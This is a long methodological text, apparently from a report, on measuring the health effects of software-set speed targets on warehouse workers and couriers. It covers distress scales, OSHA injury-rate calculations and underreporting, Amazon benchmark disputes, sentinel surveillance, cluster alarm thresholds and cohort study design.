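Many surveys measure distress with the K6, a set of six questions developed by Ronald Kessler and colleagues. It asks how often in the past 30 days a person felt nervous, hopeless, restless or worthless, felt so depressed that nothing could cheer them up, or felt that everything was an effort. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, so totals range from 0 to 24. A total of 13 or more usually indicates serious distress. Researchers should also compare average scores, because a new system could raise a thousand workers' scores from 6 to 9 without changing the number who score 13 or more.

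The Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire (COPSOQ) covers sleep, stress and burnout. Its sleep questions ask how often in the past four weeks a person slept badly, had trouble falling asleep, or woke too early or several times in the night. Researchers convert the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. COPSOQ also asks about working conditions, including pace and influence over one's work. A speed target may affect people's health through these conditions, so a researcher who combined them with the sleep questions into one "stress" score would partly be measuring the target itself. COPSOQ cannot diagnose an illness or show that work caused it.

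| Outcome | Catches early | Catches late | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-aid visits | Aches, small cuts | Pain that workers hide at first | Distress, poor sleep |
| Recordable injuries | Falls and cuts that need treatment | Tendon and back injuries | Distress, poor sleep |
| Restricted duty or days away | Fractures, bad sprains | Lasting MSDs | Pain that people work through |
| Severe injury reports | Amputations, crushed limbs | Very little | Most MSDs, distress |
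| Compensation claims | Accidents with medical bills | MSDs | Most stress, uninsured couriers |
| Sickness absence | Sudden injuries | Depression, burnout, back pain | People who can't afford a day off |
| Pain, distress and sleep questions | Pain, low mood, poor sleep | Lasting pain and distress | People who have already left |

Even a correctly kept employer's log misses nearly all distress, because OSHA treats a mental illness as work-related only if the worker volunteers a health professional's opinion that it is. A study of speed targets could cover both slow and sudden injuries by combining the log with a pain questionnaire every few months. Adding the K6 distress scale would take only a couple of minutes.

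### Calculating a rate

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) defines the standard American rate as the number of cases × 200,000 ÷ the hours all employees worked. The 200,000 represents 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A warehouse with 25 recordable cases in 1,000,000 hours has a rate of 25 × 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5.0 per 100 full-time workers.

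Using headcount instead of hours worked can distort the injury rate. A million hours is the work of 500 full-time employees, but if most people stay six months, about 1,000 may work in the warehouse over a year. Dividing 25 injuries by 1,000 people gives 2.5 per 100 instead of 5, which makes the warehouse look half as dangerous because so many people quit. Rates are harder to calculate for couriers who work through apps, since people outside the company may not know their hours or how far they ride.

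A single building's rate is also imprecise. With only 25 cases, a rate of 5.0 has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 7.4, so a rise to 6.5 the next year could easily be chance. The Senate HELP Committee's report describes a warehouse in Spokane, Washington, that had 27 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, the highest rate of any Amazon warehouse. That rate is far too high to be chance alone, but bad luck probably contributed to it, since it was the highest of 419 warehouses that year. It will therefore tend to fall the next year even if nothing at the warehouse changes.

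### What OSHA publishes

OSHA collects injury records through a website called the Injury Tracking Application. Workplaces with 20 to 249 employees in listed industries, and most with 250 or more, must file a yearly summary of their cases and hours. Workplaces with 100 or more employees in certain higher-risk industries must also file a report on each case. For 2024, OSHA received 392,735 summaries, which covered 1,478,310 cases, and 688,575 reports on individual cases.

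OSHA has continued the collection in 2026. Its *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Data* offers both kinds of file for injuries in 2025, submitted between 1 January and 15 March 2026. The website accepts late reports until the end of December, so rates from the March file may change. The government published its rulemaking plans in July 2026. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the plans, lists 30 OSHA items, none of which would end electronic filing.

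According to OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Case Detail Data Dictionary* (2026), each case report gives the workplace, the worker's job title, the date, the outcome and the number of days away or restricted. It also gives the time the shift began and the time of the injury, so researchers can see whether injuries cluster at a particular point in the shift, such as the tenth hour. The employer describes in its own words what the worker was doing and what happened. OSHA searched these descriptions and found 550 incidents involving robots in manufacturing in 2024.

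The form has no field for a speed target, an achieved rate or the software in use. The descriptions are unlikely to include this information, because the form asks what object or substance harmed the employee, and a target is neither. An employer might write that a picker strained a shoulder reaching for a box without mentioning that the picker was behind schedule. Finding no mention of "quota" in the descriptions would not show that quotas were harmless.

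The files also lack the hours worked in each job. A researcher can count the injured pickers in a building but can't calculate their injury rate, because the only denominator covers everyone there, including office staff. The same problem affects OSHA's finding that about 32% of reported incidents happened in a worker's first year. If first-year workers put in a third of all hours, as they might in a trade with high turnover, they would face no extra risk. OSHA also withholds age and sex from the public files, although both could be confounders.

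MSDs, the injuries most relevant to work speed, don't have their own column on the log. OSHA proposed one but withdrew the proposal in July 2025. According to Mondaq's *OSHA Proposes Changes to Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*, the agency concluded that the column was unnecessary for national statistics, enforcement or employers. Employers must still record any MSD that meets the ordinary test, but researchers have to find those cases through the written descriptions or through injury-type codes, which a computer program assigns after the year ends. The codes for 2025 should arrive by January 2027. They are broad, so anyone studying tendon injuries will still need to check them against a sample of descriptions.

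### Injuries missing from the records

Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) describes an audit which found that an average of 59% of establishments failed to submit their required reports between 2016 and 2020. OSHA could not tell whether a given establishment had to report, which made it hard to pursue those that failed to do so. More establishments file now, but comparisons between Amazon and "other warehouses" in these data still include only the warehouses that filed.

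Injury reports can also omit many injuries at workplaces that do file. The Senate HELP Committee obtained an Amazon document that listed more than 18,000 MSDs at one type of facility in 2018–2020, of which 5,775, or less than a third, were recordable. Amazon may have classified the rest correctly. It runs first-aid centres in its warehouses, and a centre that encourages workers to come in with early aches will see many cases that need only ice. A company without such centres might have the same number of sore shoulders and no record of them. An analysis of recordable injuries can therefore miss much of workers' pain, even when the employer follows the rules.

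Inspections provide better evidence that Amazon broke the rules. The Committee counted recordkeeping violations at 20 or more Amazon facilities since 2022. At one warehouse in New York, OSHA found that the company had failed to record 11 injuries that needed more than first aid, all within a month and a half. At another in Texas, OSHA noticed a suspiciously low injury rate and learned that the site had listed only 7% of 476 injuries as recordable. Amazon has called its recordkeeping failures "one-off clerical errors", which is hard to reconcile with 11 omissions in six weeks at one site. But inspectors do not choose sites at random, so their findings can't establish what share of Amazon's injuries is missing from its records. They can also cite only errors from the previous six months.

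Safety staff also told the Committee about pressure to keep the number of recordable injuries down, partly by treating workers on site instead of sending them to a doctor. These staff chose to speak to an investigation critical of the company. Their accounts still suggest a problem for research, because delaying a referral can worsen an injury while keeping it off the log.

A study of algorithmic management can mislead if the groups it compares record different shares of their cases. Suppose the true rate is 9 per 100 workers with a speed target and 6 without one, a ratio of 1.5. If the sites with targets record 60% of their cases and the others record 90%, both will report a rate of 5.4, and the target will look harmless. If all sites missed 40% of their cases, the rates would be too low but the ratio would still be 1.5. Researchers can test for such differences by giving workers at both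 kinds of site a pain questionnaire and checking how many of those who needed a doctor appear on the log.

### Days away and light duty

An employer can lower its lost-time rate, a common measure of severity that counts only cases with days away from work, without preventing any injuries. Suppose that of the 25 cases in a million hours at the warehouse described earlier, 15 led to days away, five to restricted duty and five to medical treatment only. The lost-time rate is 3.0. The next year the warehouse has the same injuries and hours, but managers find desk jobs for ten of the 15 people who would have stayed at home. The lost-time rate falls to 1.0, while the recordable rate remains at 5.0.

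Some of those ten people may recover better at a desk than at home, and they keep their wages, but others may be in too much pain to be at work. The lost-time rate is the same in either case. The DART rate, which combines days away, restricted duty and transfers, is a safer measure. It would be 4.0 in both years.

In its update for 2025, Amazon reported that the lost-time rate in its US warehouses had fallen 79% over six years, while the recordable rate had fallen 39%. Injuries may have become less serious, or the company may have moved more injured workers to light duty. The Nation (2024) cited an analysis by the National Employment Law Project, a group that campaigns for workers' rights, which put Amazon's light-duty rate at 5.1 per 100 workers, compared with 1.6 at other warehouses. An Amazon representative replied that the reporting categories were "subjective" and that competitors file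 under different industry codes. If the categories are subjective, that is another reason to count lost-time and light-duty cases together.

The committee's report describes an even simpler way to reduce the count, which is to limit a worker's light duty to the day of the injury. A restriction on that day alone does not make the case recordable. A slide from a 2022 Amazon presentation appears to recommend this. The injury would still be recordable for another reason, such as the worker being given a prescription.

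Restricted duty can also account for an increase in cases. Cases among US couriers and messengers rose from 67,500 in 2024 to 75,200 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Cases with restricted duty or a transfer rose by 9,500, so all other cases fell by about 1,800. A researcher who counted only cases with days away from work would have missed the rise.

### Choosing a benchmark

Amazon and its critics mostly agree on how many injuries the company reports but disagree about what to compare that number with. The Committee calculated injury rates for Amazon's warehouses from OSHA's files and compared them with the official averages for warehouses with 1,000 or more employees, the comparison Amazon prefers.

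| Year | Amazon warehouses, injuries per 100 workers | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

The average for warehouses of every size in 2023 was 4.8. Amazon's rate was 36% above that and 21% above the average for large warehouses. The company compared its warehouses of all sizes with large ones, although only 168 of its 419 warehouses had 1,000 or more employees. It is reasonable to compare large warehouses with each other, because they generally have higher rates and may differ from smaller ones in their goods, layout or recordkeeping.

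The more serious flaw is that Amazon makes up most of the group it is compared with. Fast Company's *Amazon Says Its Warehouses Have Become Safer* reports NELP's finding that Amazon had 79% of the workers in these large warehouses in 2023 and 86% of the injuries. Amazon therefore looks only 9% worse than the group average (86/79 = 1.09). The other companies had 21% of the workers and 14% of the injuries, or 0.67 times the average. Compared with those companies alone, Amazon's rate was about 63% higher, if hours per worker were similar.

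Removing Amazon from the official average does not give a reliable rate for its competitors. If 79% of workers had a rate of 6.54 and the average was 5.4, the rest would have a rate of only 1.1, which is less than half the average for all private industry and implausible for warehouse work. The 6.54 figure comes from OSHA's files and covers Amazon's warehouses of every size, while 5.4 is an estimate from a separate government survey. Both numbers in a comparison should come from the same source and cover the same kinds of workplace.

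For warehouses of all sizes, NELP put Amazon's 2023 injury rate 71% above that of other employers, and the Committee called it nearly double. The true gap is narrower if small competitors log a smaller share of their injuries than Amazon does, and wider if Amazon's first-aid centres keep more injuries off the log.

Each side also chooses a convenient starting year, so a graph of every year is harder to manipulate than any single percentage. Amazon measures its progress from 2019, when its rate was the highest in the Committee's series. *Failure To Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, starts in 2020, the last full year before Amazon announced a plan to halve its injury rate by 2025. It found that the rate fell about 10% by 2024, from 6.6 to 6.0. The Committee noted that the 2019 rate was 24% higher than the rate two years earlier, which implies a rate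 of about 7.3 in 2017 and a fall of about 10% between 2017 and 2023.

Amazon reports that the recordable rate in its US warehouses fell 16% from 2024 to 2025. A 39% fall from the Committee's 2019 figure of 9.01 would put the rate at about 5.5 per 100 workers. This estimate is approximate because Amazon has reported a 24% fall between 2019 and 2023, while the Committee's figures show 27%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a 2025 rate of 4.4 for injuries in warehousing and storage, down from 4.6, and adding illnesses would bring it to about 4.5. Amazon's rate would then be roughly 20% above the industry average, which includes Amazon.

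The latest figures from the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, show that serious injuries were nearly twice as frequent in Amazon's warehouses as in others in 2024. Anyone can now repeat that comparison for 2025 with OSHA's files. A 16% fall in the rate in one year is substantial, and if better recordkeeping had been the main change, the rate would have risen.

None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of algorithmic management. Other warehouses also use scanners and speed targets, and Amazon differs from them in its goods, robots, turnover and first-aid centres. To learn whether working faster injures people, researchers have to compare people who work at different speeds, as Amazon did in internal studies.

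## Setting up sentinel surveillance

It takes months to accumulate enough cases to measure an injury rate, and a badly chosen speed target could hurt many people in that time. Sentinel surveillance instead starts from a sentinel event, a single case of injury or illness that is enough to indicate a preventable failure and justify an investigation. When a doctor reports one, health officials go to the workplace, look for the cause and check whether colleagues have the same problem.

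### From maternal deaths to SENSOR

The method began in medicine. In New York City in the 1930s, investigators gathered the facts of every maternal death and a group of obstetricians reviewed them. Maternal deaths then fell rapidly, though the first effective drugs against bacterial infection also arrived in that decade. *Sentinel Health Events (Occupational)* (Rutstein, Mullan and colleagues, 1983, reprinted 1984) applied the same approach to work. It listed 50 conditions for which researchers had already documented a responsible agent and the industries and occupations where people encountered it. A single case of any of these conditions should make a doctor ask why it happened. One is a rare liver cancer that vinyl chloride causes in workers who turn it into plastic.

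Doctors often missed the connection with work. Rutstein and colleagues cite a test of 67 physicians taking a lung pathology course. Only six recognised asbestosis on a slide the teachers had chosen as a straightforward example, although 75% to 80% correctly diagnosed "mystery" diseases unrelated to work.

In 1987 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research agency for workplace health, began paying states to run the Sentinel Event Notification System for Occupational Risks (SENSOR). Many states already required doctors to report occupational disease, but most had too few staff to respond, and many gave doctors no list of what to report. *Sentinel event notification system for occupational risks* (Baker, 1988) describes a design in which selected doctors, clinics and laboratories report certain conditions to a centre, usually in the state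 health department. The centre confirms the case, checks co-workers, inspects the workplace or asks another agency to do so, and recommends changes.

By early 1988, ten states had surveillance projects, choosing from six conditions: silicosis, occupational asthma, pesticide poisoning, lead poisoning, noise-induced hearing loss and carpal tunnel syndrome, which is numbness or pain in the hand from a compressed nerve at the wrist. Carpal tunnel syndrome is the most useful precedent for tracking harm from speed targets, because it can be caused by repeated hand movements or by conditions unrelated to work, such as diabetes and pregnancy.

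### A success and a limit in Michigan

Michigan has tracked work-related asthma for longer than any other state. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman count 3,634 confirmed cases at 2,601 workplaces in *The Burden of Work-related Asthma in Michigan, 1988–2018*. State inspectors visited 806 of those workplaces, where 10,493 co-workers filled in a confidential questionnaire. Of these co-workers, 1,622 (15%) reported either asthma that began after they took the job or frequent wheezing, breathlessness or chest tightness at work, an average of about two people per inspection. Inspectors sampled the air on 571 visits and found a known cause of asthma above the legal limit on only 30, so air measurements would rarely have led them to these workplaces.

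Some of the 1,622 workers would have wheezed in any job, and the state did not survey similar workplaces without a reported case for comparison. The result still supports following cases back to the workplace, particularly for hazards such as picking targets, for which nobody has established a reliable safe limit.

The scheme's main weakness was its reliance on doctors, who grew tired of reporting. Confirmed cases fell from 3.5 to 2.0 per 100,000 workers between the first and last decades. Reilly and colleagues attribute the fall partly to safer factories and partly to this fatigue, and estimate that such schemes find less than half of all cases. A falling count of sentinel cases is therefore weak evidence that work has become safer.

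Massachusetts had a similar problem with carpal tunnel syndrome. *Surveillance of work-related carpal tunnel syndrome in Massachusetts, 1992-1997* (2001) combined doctors' reports with compensation claims and found 4,836 cases. Only 6% appeared in both sources. The overlap would have been far larger if each source had captured most cases. The doctors' reports helped officials choose workplaces to visit but were of limited use for identifying the most dangerous industries.

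Reporting also achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. Reilly and colleagues describe a man at an adhesives factory who saw clinicians 18 times about his breathing before he died of an asthma attack at work. Four of those visits were company-provided examinations, yet nobody moved him away from the chemicals. Reviewers then read the medical records of 18 co-workers and found worrying changes in five.

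### Why silicosis is easier than back pain

Silicosis is lung scarring caused by breathing silica dust, and people rarely breathe enough of it outside work. One confirmed case is therefore good evidence that a workplace exposed someone to the dust. But *Twenty–Nine Year Summary of Silicosis in Michigan* (Rosenman and Reilly, 2019) reports that the scarring generally takes 20 years or more to develop, so the workplace responsible may have closed by the time a case is confirmed.

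The delay is usually shorter for back pain, but the cause is much less certain. Suppose 30 of 100 pickers would have back pain in a year without a speed target, and a target adds six. No examination can identify which six of the 36 patients have back pain because of the target, and a doctor who blamed the target in every case would usually be wrong. Investigators can learn more from the number of cases, and from whether they occurred in the same task soon after the same change. Even then, 36 cases where 30 were expected could easily be due to chance.

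Carpal tunnel syndrome lies between these extremes. NIOSH's *Surveillance in Occupational Health and Safety* (1989) argues that some hand tasks raise the risk so much that officials can attribute a case to work confidently enough for surveillance if the patient did those tasks before the symptoms began. It gives stress-related symptoms a lower priority because they are harder to prevent. This reason is weaker when the suspected cause is a number in a program, which an employer can change within a day.

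Crashes and collapses in heat also have many causes, but they happen at a known minute. An investigator can reconstruct what instructions the worker was getting from the app or scanner at that time, so a single case can justify a workplace visit. For slow disorders such as back pain, investigators should usually keep a single report on file until they receive others like it.

### Writing case definitions

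A case definition sets out who counts as a case. NIOSH's definition of work-related carpal tunnel syndrome has three parts: symptoms, an objective finding such as an abnormal nerve test, and evidence that the job involved risky hand movements or that co-workers doing similar tasks had the same disorder. The table below applies this approach to software-directed work.

| Event | Health evidence | Work evidence |
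|---|---|---|
| Disabling wrist or back disorder in a new hire | Symptoms for a week or more, a clinician's findings, and at least three days off or on restricted duty | Started the job within the past 90 days and had a speed target before the symptoms began |
| Crash during a timed delivery | An injury that needs emergency care | Happened between accepting an order and delivering it, while the app showed or recorded a deadline |
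| Collapse in heat under a target | Fainting, confusion or heatstroke | Happened on a hot shift with a speed target or automatic recording of pauses |
| Suicide attempt after automated dismissal | An attempt that a clinician has confirmed | Happened within 30 days of software ending or suspending the person's work, or recommending that a manager do so |

The time limits are judgements that a pilot should test. Ninety days is convenient in California because warehouse workers there can request that much of their own speed data. Restricting the wrist and back definition to new hires makes it less likely that older injuries explain the cases, but it misses disorders that take a year to develop.

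A suicide attempt needs particular care. It rarely has one cause, and the fact that it followed a dismissal does not prove that the dismissal led to it. Officials should contact the patient only with consent and through the treating clinicians. They can still examine whether the employer gave a reason for the dismissal, whether a person reviewed the decision and whether the worker could appeal. The employer can improve these practices without waiting for proof that the dismissal led to the attempt.

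Doctors don't need to apply these definitions. NIOSH wanted them to report any suspected case through a simple process, while the health department collected the missing details and decided which reports counted as cases. NIOSH's surveillance definitions could also be looser than those used for treatment or compensation, because checking a mistaken report takes only a phone call, while missing a case may leave colleagues at risk.

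Officials should also count the same injuries in people without a target and find out how many hours each group worked. If 30 of 40 disabling wrist disorders in pickers occurred under a target, that would point to a higher risk only if pickers with a target worked less than three quarters of all pickers' hours.

### Choosing reporters and questions

Emergency departments are the obvious choice to report crashes and collapses, and clinics and physiotherapists are the obvious choice for wrist and back problems. Insurers hold claims from patients whose doctors never report cases. Unions can learn of dismissals or new work targets that hospitals wouldn't know about. Michigan State University, which helps run the state's programme, draws on reports from doctors, hospitals, the compensation agency, the poison centre and co-workers. It also started surveillance of work-related amputations, burns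 and crushing injuries, so the method already covers sudden injuries as well as slow diseases.

Each source has its own bias. Staff at an employer's clinic know the job but depend on the employer, and a union in a dispute has a reason to find cases. Officials should confirm reports from every source in the same way. The small overlap in Massachusetts is a good reason to use at least two sources.

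Recruiting a few committed reporters may work better than requiring everyone to report. *Epidemiological and performance indicators for occupational health services*, a Belgian study, suggests selecting motivated occupational physicians by region, industry and ability to diagnose accurately. They would probably send better data, although their patients may not represent all workers. Sending reporters regular summaries of what happened to their cases, which Baker also proposed, might reduce the fatigue seen in Michigan.

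Many clinicians do not ask about work at all. *Occupation and environment in internal medicine* proposes five routine questions to identify a patient's job, tasks, exposures, symptoms and other people at risk. For software-directed work, a nurse could add a few more:

- What were you doing when the injury happened or the pain began?
- Did a screen, scanner or app give you a speed or a deadline, and what was it?
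- Were you meeting it?
- When did it last change?
- What happens to people who fall behind?

For couriers, the form should also include questions about speeding, running red lights, phone use and how long they have done the work. *Workers' Health under Algorithmic Management* (Vignola, Baron and colleagues, 2023) cites an interview study in which newer couriers felt more pressure to hurry than experienced ones. Patients may understate their own risk-taking if they think an insurer or the police will see the answers.

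Few patients will know the software version, but with a photograph of the screen, the name of the app and the time of the injury, an investigator can ask the company which version and settings were running.

### Investigating a report

The investigator's first job is to preserve the records. Rutstein and colleagues warned that a workplace could change completely in the decades between an exposure to asbestos and the cancer it caused. When software manages the work, evidence can be lost within a week, because an update may replace the target and routine deletion may remove the scans. On the day a case is reported, the investigator should write to the employer and ask it to keep the target history, raw scan times, warnings and update dates for the worker's team.

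The investigator then has to find the relevant co-workers. In an asthma case, these are the people who breathe the same air. When the suspected hazard is a speed target, they are the people given the same target for the same task, some of whom may work in another city. For a courier, they are others who work through the same app under the same pay and deadline rules, and outsiders often don't know how many there are.

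A confidential survey should include a comparison group, which the Michigan inspections lacked. Suppose 12 of 60 pickers on a new target report numb hands, compared with 6 of 60 who do the same job on the old one. The prevalence ratio is 2.0, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.0, which is too imprecise to prove that the new target caused the numbness. The result would still justify returning to the old target for a few months and tracking symptoms, since the change costs little and is reversible.

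The findings have to reach someone who can change the system. A shift supervisor can move one worker to lighter duties but may have no control over a target set by head office or a software vendor. The report should go to whoever controls the target, with copies to the site's safety committee and the union if there is one, and should ask for a reply by a specific date. It should not identify the patient, although this is hard to avoid in a small team, such as one of six people.

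Regulators can add pressure only within their powers. Michigan generally inspected workplaces for asthma only where it had an enforceable standard for the suspected exposure. No OSHA standard sets a maximum picking rate, so under the same rule inspectors would not investigate most speed targets. A surveillance scheme for software-directed work therefore needs the power, or at least the employer's agreement, to investigate legal targets.

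### Setting an alarm for clusters

For back and wrist disorders, officials need a rule for when several cases are too many. The warehouse in the earlier example, with 500 full-time workers and 25 recordable cases a year, averages 25 / 12 = 2.1 cases a month. If cases occur independently and the risk stays constant, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k cases is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where m is the expected number. The chances of zero to five cases add up to 98%, so the chance of six or more is about 2%.

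Six cases in a month therefore looks alarming to someone watching one warehouse, where chance alone would produce such a month about once in four years. But a state official watching 200 such sites sees 2,400 site-months a year, so about 47 false alarms a year (2,400 × 0.0198), or nearly one a week, would come from warehouses where nothing had changed.

| Alarm rule | Chance in an ordinary month | False alarms a year at 200 sites | Chance of an alarm within six months if a site's risk doubles |
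|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more cases | 2.0% | 47 | 81% |
| 7 or more cases | 0.6% | 13 | 56% |
| 8 or more cases | 0.1% | 3 | 32% |

Raising the threshold from six to eight removes more than nine in ten false alarms, but most sites where the risk has doubled would then go undetected for at least six months. If the risk doubled at ten of the 200 sites for a whole year, officials could expect about 29 genuine alarms and 45 false ones with a threshold of six, compared with about seven genuine and three false with a threshold of eight. At the higher threshold, nearly half of the ten sites would never trigger an alarm during the year.

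The best threshold depends on how much work each alarm creates. If each one required a week of inspection, a small office could not handle 47 false alarms. A sensible compromise is for officials to telephone a site when it reaches six cases and ask which tasks and body parts were involved and whether a target or program had changed. They could then inspect only if the cases had something in common.

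Counting only the injuries that a new target is likely to cause helps more than adjusting the threshold. Suppose six of the site's 25 yearly cases are wrist or shoulder disorders in pickers, or 0.5 a month. An alarm set at three such cases in a month would produce about 35 false alarms a year across the 200 sites. If a new target tripled these disorders without affecting other injuries, this alarm would have a 19% chance of sounding each month. The alarm set at six cases of any type would have only a 9% chance, because falls and cuts would obscure the change.

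Officials also have to adjust the expected number for hours worked. If staff work 50% more hours in December, the expected number rises to 3.1 cases, and the chance of six or more rises to about 10%. Without an adjustment, about 19 of the 200 sites would set off false alarms in that month alone. Officials should also choose the injuries, the period and the threshold before they look at the data, because almost any warehouse will appear to have a cluster if someone chooses them afterwards. No threshold can detect injuries that a site leaves off its log.

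### Who could run a scheme now

In the United States, state health departments are the natural choice to run sentinel surveillance, and many of them rely on NIOSH for money and advice. NIOSH has shown interest in the subject. In 2022 its director, Howard, wrote that employers should add work intensification and loss of autonomy to their risk assessments.

NIOSH is in a weaker position in 2026. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report by mine-safety campaigners, describes mass layoffs there since January 2025. NIOSH's parent agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), cut 30% of its workforce and was still slow to hire in October, according to ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). In June, a House committee approved a 2027 budget that would cut funding for worker-protection agencies, according to *Republican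 budget worsens underfunding of worker protection agencies* (Poydock, 2026). That vote was only one step in the budget process.

Some surveillance has continued. In August NIOSH published findings that 32% of veteran underground coal miners in Central Appalachia have black lung disease. Occupational Health & Safety's *CDC Seeks Comments on Paperwork for NIOSH Spirometry Course Approvals* (2026) reported that in late November the CDC sought comments on the paperwork for approving courses that train technicians to give breathing tests, including tests for the national programme that monitors miners. These are established programmes for dust diseases, so we can infer little from them about whether NIOSH could start a new one for speed targets.

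NIOSH funded occupational health surveillance in 26 states around 2020, according to *Evaluating Oregon's occupational public health surveillance system*, but much of that work analyses existing records and does not follow individual cases. CDC's *Surveillance for Silicosis*, which covers 2003 to 2011, named only Michigan and New Jersey as states still investigating silicosis case by case. A state planning a new scheme should secure its federal grant before it recruits doctors.

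California, New York and Oregon look like the best places for an American pilot. All three had early SENSOR projects and now have warehouse quota laws that could help investigators obtain the targets set for workers. Michigan has the most experience of tracing cases but no such law.

In Europe, Italy is a promising candidate. *The Italian National Surveillance System for Occupational Injuries* (Campo, Cegolon and colleagues, 2020) describes a national system that covered fatal injuries from 2002 to 2016. Italy also met the deadline for the platform work directive, so investigators of a courier's crash could combine experience of injury surveillance with new rights to the app's data. In 2013, occupational health specialists in Belgium and the Netherlands launched SIGNAAL, an online system for doctors to report illnesses with a suspected new cause at work. This open reporting suits harm from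 software better than a fixed list of known diseases. Such projects often depend on short-term funding, so anyone planning to build on these networks would need to confirm that they still have the staff to investigate cases.

A union, two emergency departments and a university could run a pilot covering one city's couriers without waiting for a government, with an ethics committee to protect patients' data. They could not force a company to hand over its algorithm's settings, but they could help injured riders request their own records and publish the patterns they found. Employers could begin sooner, because a large warehouse company already has the first-aid notes, the work targets and the dates of software updates. It can also change the targets itself.

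## Following workers over time and using software rollouts as experiments

A sentinel case can justify going back to an old speed target, but it can't show how many injuries the new target causes. To find that out, researchers have to follow a cohort of workers, compare injury rates under different targets, and learn why some workers got the higher target and others didn't. Companies often install software at some sites months before others. Such a rollout can come close to an experiment if researchers know the installation dates and the reasons for the order of the sites.

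### Building the cohort

Follow-up should begin on each worker's first day, because new workers get hurt most often. *Association between Occupational Injury and Subsequent Employment Termination* cites early American data in which injury rates peaked in the first three months of a job, and *Job tenure and work injuries* (Bena, Giraudo and colleagues, 2013) treats the higher risk of new workers as long established. A study that began with everyone on the payroll in January would miss anyone who got hurt and quit in December.

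Epidemiologists call this error left truncation, and it is hard to avoid completely. *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* included only people who joined the company after follow-up began in 1941, but they had to complete three years of work before entering the study, so it still excluded anyone who left sooner. In a warehouse where most people stay six months, a three-year rule would exclude almost everyone, and even a three-month rule would exclude the period of greatest risk.

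The next step is to link personnel files, which show who worked where and when, to the logs of targets and to health records. Studies of American aluminium workers show that this kind of linkage can work on a large scale. *Piecewise exponential models to assess the influence of job-specific experience* joined personnel data on 81,301 hourly workers at 207 plants to a company database of injuries, without using questionnaires. *Expert ratings of job demand and job control as predictors of injury* calculated how long each worker at eight plants spent in each job during 2004 and 2005, and counted both serious injuries and those that needed only first aid. Experts had rated the demands of each job in late 2003, so the injuries could not have influenced the ratings. A warehouse study could use the same design with dated targets in place of the ratings.

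Linking each person's survey answers over time requires a reliable identifier. Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, matched two rounds of a survey by the last four digits of each person's phone number. That protects privacy, but among 400 people about eight pairs would share the same four digits by chance. Employee numbers are safer if a third party, such as a hospital, replaces them with codes so that researchers don't see names and the employer doesn't see who reported pain.

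Researchers then add up the time each worker spends under each target, called person-time and measured in person-years. Suppose Ana starts on 1 January with a target of 300 items an hour, moves to 400 on 1 July and hurts her shoulder on 1 October. She contributes six months to the 300 group, and three months and one injury to the 400 group.

Researchers should count Ana's time under each target separately, because putting her in the 400 group for all nine months can produce absurd results. Suppose 1,000 people start at a target of 300, and 50 get hurt and leave in the first six months. The other 950 move to 400, and 48 of them get hurt in the next six months. If researchers classified people by the highest target they ever had, the 400 group would have 48 injuries among 950 people, while the 300 group would contain only the 50 people who were hurt in the first six months. Splitting each person's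 time by target gives about 10 injuries per 100 person-years under both targets.

#### Keeping track of people who leave

Cohorts shrink over time. *Using “Big Data” to Capture Overall Health Status* began with 14,161 people who worked at the aluminium company Alcoa in 1996, and only 5,962 of them remained in the data by 2011. A warehouse could lose the same share of its workers in a few months, and the people who leave may be in worse health than those who stay.

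Health records that don't depend on the employer are the best way to keep following workers who change jobs. *Linking individual medicare health claims data with work-life claims* matched 8,321 of 10,571 people over 65 from an aluminium company to Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Medicare is of little use for studying young warehouse pickers, but Canadian provinces insure people of all ages. *Risk of Raynaud's Phenomenon Among Workers in the Occupational Disease Surveillance System* linked the compensation claims of 826,350 workers in Ontario to their provincial health insurance, which they keep when they change jobs. However, Ontario's system includes only people who have already made a compensation claim, and it records their occupations but not their speed targets.

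A warehouse study could ask new workers for a personal phone number and permission to link their health records, then send them a short pain questionnaire every three months, even after they leave. After workers leave, their time no longer counts in the warehouse's rate of new injuries, but they still belong in a study of lasting pain or depression. *Unstable hours, unequal health*, an American study of irregular working hours, similarly followed people whether or not they still had a job. It counted a health problem that limited someone's work as a harmful outcome, whereas many studies would have recorded the person as a dropout.

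### What to adjust for

A causal diagram joins variables with arrows that run from cause to effect. For a speed target, one chain of arrows runs from the target to the achieved rate, then to tendon strain and injury. Another runs from the target to time pressure, then to distress. An arrow also runs from heavy goods to injury and, if managers set targets according to the goods, a second runs from heavy goods to the target. Arrows from injury lead to its later effects, such as slower work, a transfer to a lighter job or a resignation.

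In this diagram, heavy goods are a confounder and time pressure is a mediator, so researchers who want the target's full effect should adjust only for the goods. In the example below, distress depends only on time pressure, which the target makes more common.

| Group | Under high time pressure | Distressed, among those under pressure | Distressed, among the rest | Distressed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
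| 1,000 workers with a target | 600 | 90 (15%) | 20 (5%) | 110 (11%) |
| 1,000 workers without one | 200 | 30 (15%) | 40 (5%) | 70 (7%) |

The target causes 40 extra cases of distress, and the risk ratio is 11 / 7 = 1.6. Adjusting for time pressure means comparing people with and without the target separately among those under pressure and those who are not, and both comparisons give a ratio of 1.0. A researcher who reported 1.0 as the effect of the target would miss all 40 extra cases.

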